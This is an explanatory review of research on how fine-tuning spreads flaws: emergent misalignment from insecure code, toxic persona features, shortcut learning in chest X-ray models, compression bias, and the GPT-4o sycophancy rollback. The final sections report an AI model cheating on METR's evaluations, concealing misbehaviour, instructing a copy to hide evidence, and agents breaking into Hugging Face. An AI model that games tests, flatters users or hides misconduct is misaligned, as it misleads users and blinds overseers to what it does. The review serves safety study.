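The first experiment concerned political balance. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,300 prompts with answers written from a strongly or moderately progressive or conservative point of view. One version was trained without labels, one with the correct label for each answer, and one with randomly shuffled labels. The models were then tested on 1,350 new pairs of requests from opposite sides of an issue, and the labelled model's prompts now described an unbiased judge. Another language model assessed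 whether the responses treated the two sides equally.

In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a sum such as 4 + 7 was correct. During reinforcement learning, it earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with one, depending on how "suggestible" the imagined judge was. The labels gave the judge's suggestibility as a percentage, from 33% to 100% in training and 0% in the test.

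| Version of the model | Even-handed on politics | Accurate on sums | Wrongly agreed with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% | 73.8% | 21.6% |

The conjecture did badly in both experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning on slanted articles made the model much less even-handed, although the slants went in both directions and the model had been fairly balanced before. On the sums, ordinary fine-tuning left the model about as sycophantic as before. The last two columns add up to 100% for the original model, so the rate of wrong agreement seems to be a percentage of all the sums. About half the users' answers were wrong, so the model was accepting nearly all the wrong answers.

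In the arithmetic experiment, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average across the range of judges, the same as correcting it. The basic reward therefore did not favour flattery over honest checking, at least for a model that couldn't see the labels. One-digit addition is easy for a modern language model, so the model could probably have learned the honest rule. It kept the habit it started with instead, which shows that the simplest fit for a pretrained model can be its existing behaviour.

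The correct labels helped in both experiments, probably because the model could learn to link the flaws to the labels. For example, it could link an article's slant to the judge described in the prompt instead of becoming slanted in general. But only six of the nine labelled runs on sums learned to follow the label, and the other three remained sycophantic. The labelled model was also still less even-handed on politics than before fine-tuning. Harris and colleagues describe the experiments as proofs of concept and treat the political scores as only a rough guide, because the model that assigned them came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles.

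### Insecure code and broad harm

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. They trained it on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI recount the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

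The controls suggest that the apparent intent behind the code mattered. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the answers contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the data presented as educational. A well-meaning teacher could have written the educational version.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic result, but at widely varying rates. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found increases of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 points on a general test of alignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four models tested, including one with 397 billion parameters. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier study that trained Qwen3-32B on insecure code and found no emergent misalignment.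 Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost always coherent.

Wang and colleagues showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any area led to broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which could often be taken as a joke.

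### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what fine-tuning on bad data had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team trained theirs on text like GPT-4o's pretraining data. They picked the 1,000 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features whose activity rose most after the fine-tuning, then turned each one up or down to see what it did.

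The feature with the strongest effect was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation alone separated every misaligned model from every aligned one among those the researchers compared.

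Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many personas, some of them bad. When the model is fine-tuned on bad car advice, making a bad persona more active lowers the loss because it makes that advice more probable. But the persona also has opinions about money, power and other people. There is some direct evidence for this from OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning. After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, it sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" or another character.

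The persona account explains why a bias towards simplicity would favour broad harm. If all the training questions are about cars, "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about cars" fit the data equally well. The narrower rule has an extra condition that never lowers the loss, so a learner biased towards simple rules should drop it, and more questions about cars would only push it further towards the broader rule. Adopting a single character may be the simplest way for a pretrained model to produce both bad car advice and talk of bank robbery, even though a person would see these as different things.

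Wang and colleagues caution that this picture may be incomplete. The misaligned models behaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's pattern of behavior. For example, turning up the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could cause such errors.

### Whether the broad change is the easier fit

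Several results suggest that very little information is enough to change a model's behavior broadly. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a complete bad answer to imitate. Misalignment still emerged, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Training very few parameters can also be enough. Researchers often fine-tune a model by freezing its parameters and training a small add-on, and Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with the smallest standard version, attached to a single part of the model.

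Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow alternative by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning schedules, which set the size of the training steps at each stage. In some runs the steps shrank smoothly, in some they shrank and then restarted at a larger size, and in others they grew and shrank repeatedly. The researchers then searched for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial advice better and was also better aligned on other questions. A large difference would have suggested that the better-aligned run had found a narrower solution.

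They found no convincing case. The largest difference on a set of 24 questions was about 17 points out of 100, but it shrank as they added questions. It was 1.5 points for alignment and 2.1 for harmlessness on 320 questions about harmful subjects, and about 4 points on 200 ordinary questions. Across the runs, models that learned the financial advice better tended to be less aligned elsewhere. The correlation between loss and the alignment score was 0.84 on the harmful subjects and 0.51 on the ordinary questions.

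This would be expected if the broad solution were the easiest to find, but the test was weak. It used one model and one dataset, and the loss curves for the smoothly shrinking schedules ended at similar values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that were equally harmful. The schedules also added no new pressure toward a narrow rule. A 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues provides more direct evidence. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability.

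### Keeping the harm narrow

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have a reason to look for narrow solutions, because a customer's data may be bad in ways nobody has noticed. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared four ways of preventing broad misalignment while still letting the model learn its narrow task, even when that task was harmful.

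Two of these methods add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a safe reference model, measured by output probabilities in one method and internal activations in the other. A broad change of character incurs a large penalty because it alters the model's answers to almost everything. The third method artificially strengthens an "evil" persona during training, presumably so that fine-tuning itself strengthens it less. The fourth mixes in ordinary examples of a helpful assistant. Mixing worked best overall when the researchers chose the examples whose probabilities differed most between an aligned model and a misaligned one.

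*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) reports that training two models to stop refusing requests about a single subject also made them refuse less often in other areas. Adding a small amount of data from the affected areas largely restored refusals there. The effect spread more between concepts that the models represented similarly in their early layers, which supports the idea that a model's existing concepts determine how far the effects of fine-tuning spread.

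The added examples give the model a reason to learn a condition that simplicity bias would otherwise lead it to drop, but it might not learn the condition developers have in mind. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave misalignment that returns in contexts resembling the bad data. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on mixtures that included insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the researchers made an ordinary question look like part of a coding task. Such a model has learned something like "be malicious when the text looks like code". It could pass a safety test of ordinary questions and then misbehave on coding tasks, without planning to deceive its testers.

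### Doubts about what the experiments measure

Some of the misalignment may have little to do with bad training data. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports on two models fine-tuned on harmless preferences, one on aesthetics and the other on crude bodily humour. By the usual definition, 5.88% of the first model's coherent answers and 4.52% of the second's were misaligned, compared with a rate of 4.01% that the paper cites for training on bad code. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on the most upvoted answers from an internet chemistry forum led to some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones.

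The loss of earlier safety training may partly explain why narrow fine-tuning makes models broadly misaligned, but it can't fully explain it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that any narrow fine-tuning wears away safety training, which would cause misalignment even if the model hadn't learned to act like a villain. However, Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and after training on bad advice it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, because of bad answers in a few narrow areas.

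The evidence on repairing misaligned models is also disputed. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on secure code after insecure code had misaligned it. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared after 120 examples. The same number of examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. This suggests that good behaviour generalises as easily as bad, and that a little training can restore the model's original character.

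In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and regularly asked it eight harmless questions. The first round of risky advice misaligned the model. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, as if the model had become resistant.

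The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. They did not establish how length had this effect. The longer answers may have given the model more training per example, or the model may have learned to use length as a shortcut, giving safe answers whenever it wrote long ones.

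Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment, so this weakens the claim that misalignment is easy to reverse more than the claim that it occurs. They studied one small model and did not repeat OpenAI's tests with secure code and health advice, so it is unclear how much of the recovery in those tests depended on length. They also found that a sudden turn in the direction of the parameter updates, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not reliably coincide with bad behaviour.

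The misalignment rate, the usual summary figure, can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that the rate depends on which model judges the answers, where the researchers set the threshold and which questions they ask. Two models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. Comparing a model with its own controls is therefore safer than comparing rates from different studies.

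### From cheating on code to other behaviour

Insecure code written for an experiment is artificial, but developers can produce similarly bad training data by accident. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model sometimes finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. Training then rewards it for cheating, and some released models do cheat. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature also became more active. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes a later study that used training like that of commercial models, where cheating on code occurred alongside sabotage and cooperation with malicious goals.

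According to the persona account, cheating leads to other bad behaviour because it is what a bad character would do. If so, teaching a model that cheating is acceptable might reduce this spread. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by first training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploiting flawed tests as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which let it earn the reward by quitting before the tests ran or by writing in the answers the tests expected. They also trained comparison models in a version of the environment without these loopholes. The documents did not prevent the cheating from leading to broader misalignment.

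Although it failed here, changing the apparent meaning of bad behaviour can work in other circumstances. Training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the data presented the code as educational. Harris and colleagues also describe inoculation prompting, in which developers write training prompts that explicitly justify the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to connect the behaviour with those prompts. In both cases, the training example itself contains the innocent explanation. The invented documents gave the explanation earlier and separately, and the model may have been able to repeat it without using it to interpret its own cheating.

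Training a model to have a good character beforehand may not be enough either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), such training did not stop OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from learning to cheat on coding tasks when reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

### Which flaws a model repairs and which it spreads

The same tendency could produce both weak-to-strong generalisation and emergent misalignment, even though they look like opposites. In each case, a pretrained model fits a narrow set of examples by making more use of a broad concept it already has. When a weak teacher labels the examples, the concept that fits best is usually the task itself, and the teacher's scattered mistakes don't fit any simple alternative. When the examples are insecure code, they all fit the model's existing concept of someone who would write such code.

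The number of bad examples matters less than what they have in common. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, wrong health advice led to mild misalignment when it made up 25% of the examples, whereas insecure code had to make up 75%. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad, though the model still scored 0% for misalignment, so a developer who checked only its answers would have missed the change.

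Developers could get the benefits of broad generalisation by making sure that any remaining errors in their data don't suggest a consistent character or motive. This will be hard if people reward flattery or tests reward cheating, because the method of supervision then produces the errors.

These results also weaken the argument that a simple solution would leave out a malicious character because it adds complexity. A pretrained model already has such characters, and fine-tuning can bring one out with little added complexity. The characters in these experiments were mostly crude and easy to detect, and none of the studies showed a model hiding a long-term goal during training, which would require more than a persona.

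## Failures observed in systems in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments designed to expose a particular failure. Models built for practical tasks also fail, and several well-documented failures can be explained without a hidden goal. These failures are harder to interpret than those in experiments because nobody planted the competing rules and developers often changed several things at once. A failure alone rarely shows whether the model learned an approximation, a shortcut or an aim of its own.

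### X-rays that gave away the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. One network, trained on X-rays from the first two sources, scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The score is the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

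The network could do well at the first two hospitals partly by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% in the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861. The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough to identify its source without the token.

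A lower score in Indiana does not prove that the network used this shortcut, because the patients and labelling methods also differed. Zech and colleagues therefore made five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the first two hospitals. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in all five datasets but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score at these two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
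|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly pneumonia was correlated with which hospital a patient came from, the higher the network scored at the original hospitals and the lower it tended to score in Indiana. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, although the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each score there is uncertain.

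Simplicity bias may not have caused the shortcut, because even an ideal learner might have used it, as with the surgical ink around skin lesions. More X-rays from the same hospitals would not have helped.

The shortcut also did less damage than the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 suggests. Networks trained on data from only one of the two hospitals scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, so the network with the shortcut may have been the best of the three there. The main danger is that a hospital would trust it too much because of the 0.931 score.

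### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. They had often taken the positive examples from one source and the negative examples from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built similar networks to see what such networks learn, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their positive examples were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and their negative examples came from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from a region of Spain.

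To find the shortcut, DeGrave and colleagues mapped which parts of each X-ray most influenced the network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows and edges of the image. They then swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the odds of COVID-19 that the network gave for the X-ray without the disease by about a million, and divided the odds for the other by nearly 300. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

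Simpler networks did no better on outside data, so excess capacity did not seem to be the cause of the lost performance. The gap also remained when Spanish X-rays counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. A shortcut is therefore the best explanation for most of the loss.

Testing a network at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. For example, Zech and colleagues note that a network meant to detect a collapsed lung might instead learn to detect the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. Such a network could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

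Both studies examined research models and did not measure harm to patients. More recent work suggests the problem persists, but the evidence is indirect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites earlier studies to argue that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to certain types of network, and that more data do not necessarily help. Careful data collection may help more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

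In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution. The second set covered a longer period, so the patients or the disease may have changed. Without a test like the marker swap, the lower score doesn't show whether the model had learned a shortcut or a poor approximation.

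### What compression removes

Compressing a trained model, by deleting parameters (pruning) or storing them with fewer bits (quantization), usually reduces average accuracy only slightly. Accuracy can fall much more on particular kinds of input.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the parameters reduced accuracy from 76.68% to 72.60%. But accuracy on 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the losses were larger than the gains. Quantization to 8 bits was milder, and the method that kept accuracy at 76.46% affected 119 classes. About 50 classes would pass the researchers' statistical test by chance, so quantization probably affected fewer than 119.

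The pruned and unpruned networks disagreed mostly about difficult images. People who examined a sample judged that 44% of the disputed images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. One would expect an approximation to fail on images like these. But the participants also considered the labels wrong or inadequate for 20% of the disputed images, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the measured loss may therefore have been disagreement with bad labels.

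In a second study, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, looked at the effect on groups of people. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures, and blond women 14%. Pruning 95% of the parameters lowered overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%, with these effects on each kind of error:

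| Error | Without pruning | With 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| labelled a man blond when he wasn't | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| labelled a woman blond when she wasn't | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| missed a blond man | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| missed a blond woman | 19.1% | 26.8% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that after pruning, the network wrongly labelled men as blond 50% more often, but made the same error only 6% more often for women. But the largest increase in percentage points was in failures to identify blond women, and the total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes. Pruning harmed some groups more than others, but which group it harmed most depends on which errors matter. The unpruned network already missed nearly two thirds of blond men, so ordinary training had done most of the harm to this small group before pruning added to it.

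Compression can also affect whether language models give stereotyped answers. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three small chatbots 12,148 questions that did not contain enough information to answer, so the right answer was always that one couldn't tell. For example, a question might mention an old person and a young person and ask which was forgetful. They asked each question five times at each level of compression, then looked at the questions on which the uncompressed model had never chosen the stereotyped answer. The table gives the share of these on which the compressed model chose it at least once.

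| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

A developer who tested the compressed model only on predicting ordinary text could easily miss this. Compressing Mistral-7B to 4 bits raised its perplexity, the standard measure of prediction error, by only 2.8%.

Rath and Maliakkal think that compression weakens the model's learned ability to withhold judgement, so it falls back on stereotypes from its pretraining. General damage to the model could also explain much of the result. A model guessing at random among the three possible answers would choose the stereotype a third of the time, and the average rate rose towards that level, from 17.5% to 24.2%. The models also became less consistent on questions where they had always chosen the stereotype. However, random guessing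 would not explain why Mistral-7B chose the stereotype more than a third of the time at 3 bits. Earlier studies of quantization and bias had mixed results, and some found little change at moderate compression.

Approximation best explains most of the harm from compression. This harm supports the claim that simplification can do damage without a hidden goal, but it is weaker evidence about simplicity bias in training. Training selects a rule that fits the data, whereas pruning and quantization change the network's parameters to save computation and may damage whatever rule it has learned.

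### An assistant that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to the ChatGPT model GPT-4o, and three days later it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

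Developers often train assistants to give answers that score well with a reward model, a network that predicts people's ratings. The reward model can learn shortcuts too. If longer answers usually contain more of what people need, it might learn to reward length, and the assistant would then learn to pad its answers. Agreement could become a shortcut in the same way, because answers that agree with users are often correct.

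But people may also rate a response higher just because it agrees with them. This is a version of the human simulator problem, and a reward model that predicted the ratings better would not fix it.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

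OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had probably helped cause the sycophancy.

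The simplest explanation is that training strengthened behaviour that the feedback rewarded. A bias towards simple rules may have helped the behaviour spread from small compliments to dangerous encouragement, but OpenAI's account contains no test of this. To find out which change was responsible, OpenAI would have to train versions that each left out one change and compare them.

The incident also doesn't show whether the model had a habit of agreeing or an aim of winning approval. Researchers could test this by telling the model that a particular user gives high ratings only to frank criticism. A model with a habit of agreeing would keep agreeing, while one that aimed for approval would start to criticise. Neither model would need a goal that extended beyond the conversation.

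### Agents that cheat on their tasks

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, could not reliably measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was because the model cheated so much. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up.

METR tries to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In its trial submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task,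 it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts with cheating, for example, removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures could underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating.

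Much of the cheating looks like a shortcut. In many training tasks, "make the tests pass" and "write a program that works" would lead to the same actions, but making the tests pass can be easier when the tests have flaws. A model could learn to do this without any goal of gaining power or affecting what happens after the task. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that rewarding such cheating can also lead to other bad behaviour. METR's evaluation did not test what caused GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

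Some of the behaviour suggests something more like an aim. METR reports that the model reasoned a good deal about the evaluation and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. A rule about passing tests would not obviously produce this behaviour. The model may have learned that cheating works only if nobody notices, which would still be an aim limited to the task. The published evidence doesn't show that it pursued one goal across many unrelated tasks, as a schemer would.

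In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's August report on the incident concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. It also credits OpenAI for not training the model's written reasoning to look good, which could have taught the model to hide its intentions. But if a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release is not enough to determine whether the problem has been solved or has become harder to see.

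METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect the rate of cheating. Running the same tasks with the loopholes closed, or with a clear warning that exploiting them counts as failure, would help show whether the model misunderstood the rules or persistently pursues a high score. The most important tests require access to OpenAI's internal systems. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

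### Accidents or steady pursuit of the wrong goal

Another approach is to ask whether a model fails in the same way each time. A model that steadily pursues the wrong goal should make consistent errors, whereas a confused one should make different errors on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

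Bias is how far a system's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Suppose a system should pump 100 litres of water. If it pumps 90 litres on every attempt, all its error is bias. If it pumps 80, 120, 90 and 110 litres, the average is right and all its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

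Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Longer attempts were also more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to harder questions leading to longer reasoning.

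The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were about equally coherent or less so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the transformers learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

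Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, perhaps safety researchers should focus less on scheming and more on accidents and badly chosen training objectives.

One weakness of this conclusion is that incoherence measures variance as a share of total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, and a large one has 10 of each. Incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though the large model makes far less error and its results vary less. Higher incoherence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more erratic or dangerous. A rare but consistent error could also do much more harm than many random ones.

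The choice of tasks matters even more. Bias can be measured only when there is a known right answer, so most of the tests were exam questions and programming problems. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for these tasks were close to what people intended. They expect consistent error to dominate when the objective is wrong, because a more capable model would get better at pursuing it. The sycophantic GPT-4o is such a case, and agents that learn to exploit flawed tests may be too. The results therefore offer little reassurance about these failures.

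Averaging several answers can also reduce randomness. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. Developers could use such methods to make a system more reliable, but its consistent errors would remain. These methods are harder to apply to an agent acting in the world, since it often can't undo an action and try again.

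A model can pursue the same aim consistently and still get varied results. An agent that looks for a loophole on every attempt but finds one on only half of them would have inconsistent results. A scheming model that misbehaved only when it thought nobody was watching could also look erratic to someone who did not know what it was responding to. To tell these cases from real confusion, researchers would have to examine what the actions in the failed attempts were for, and change the circumstances one at a time to see whether the supposed aim still predicts what the model does.
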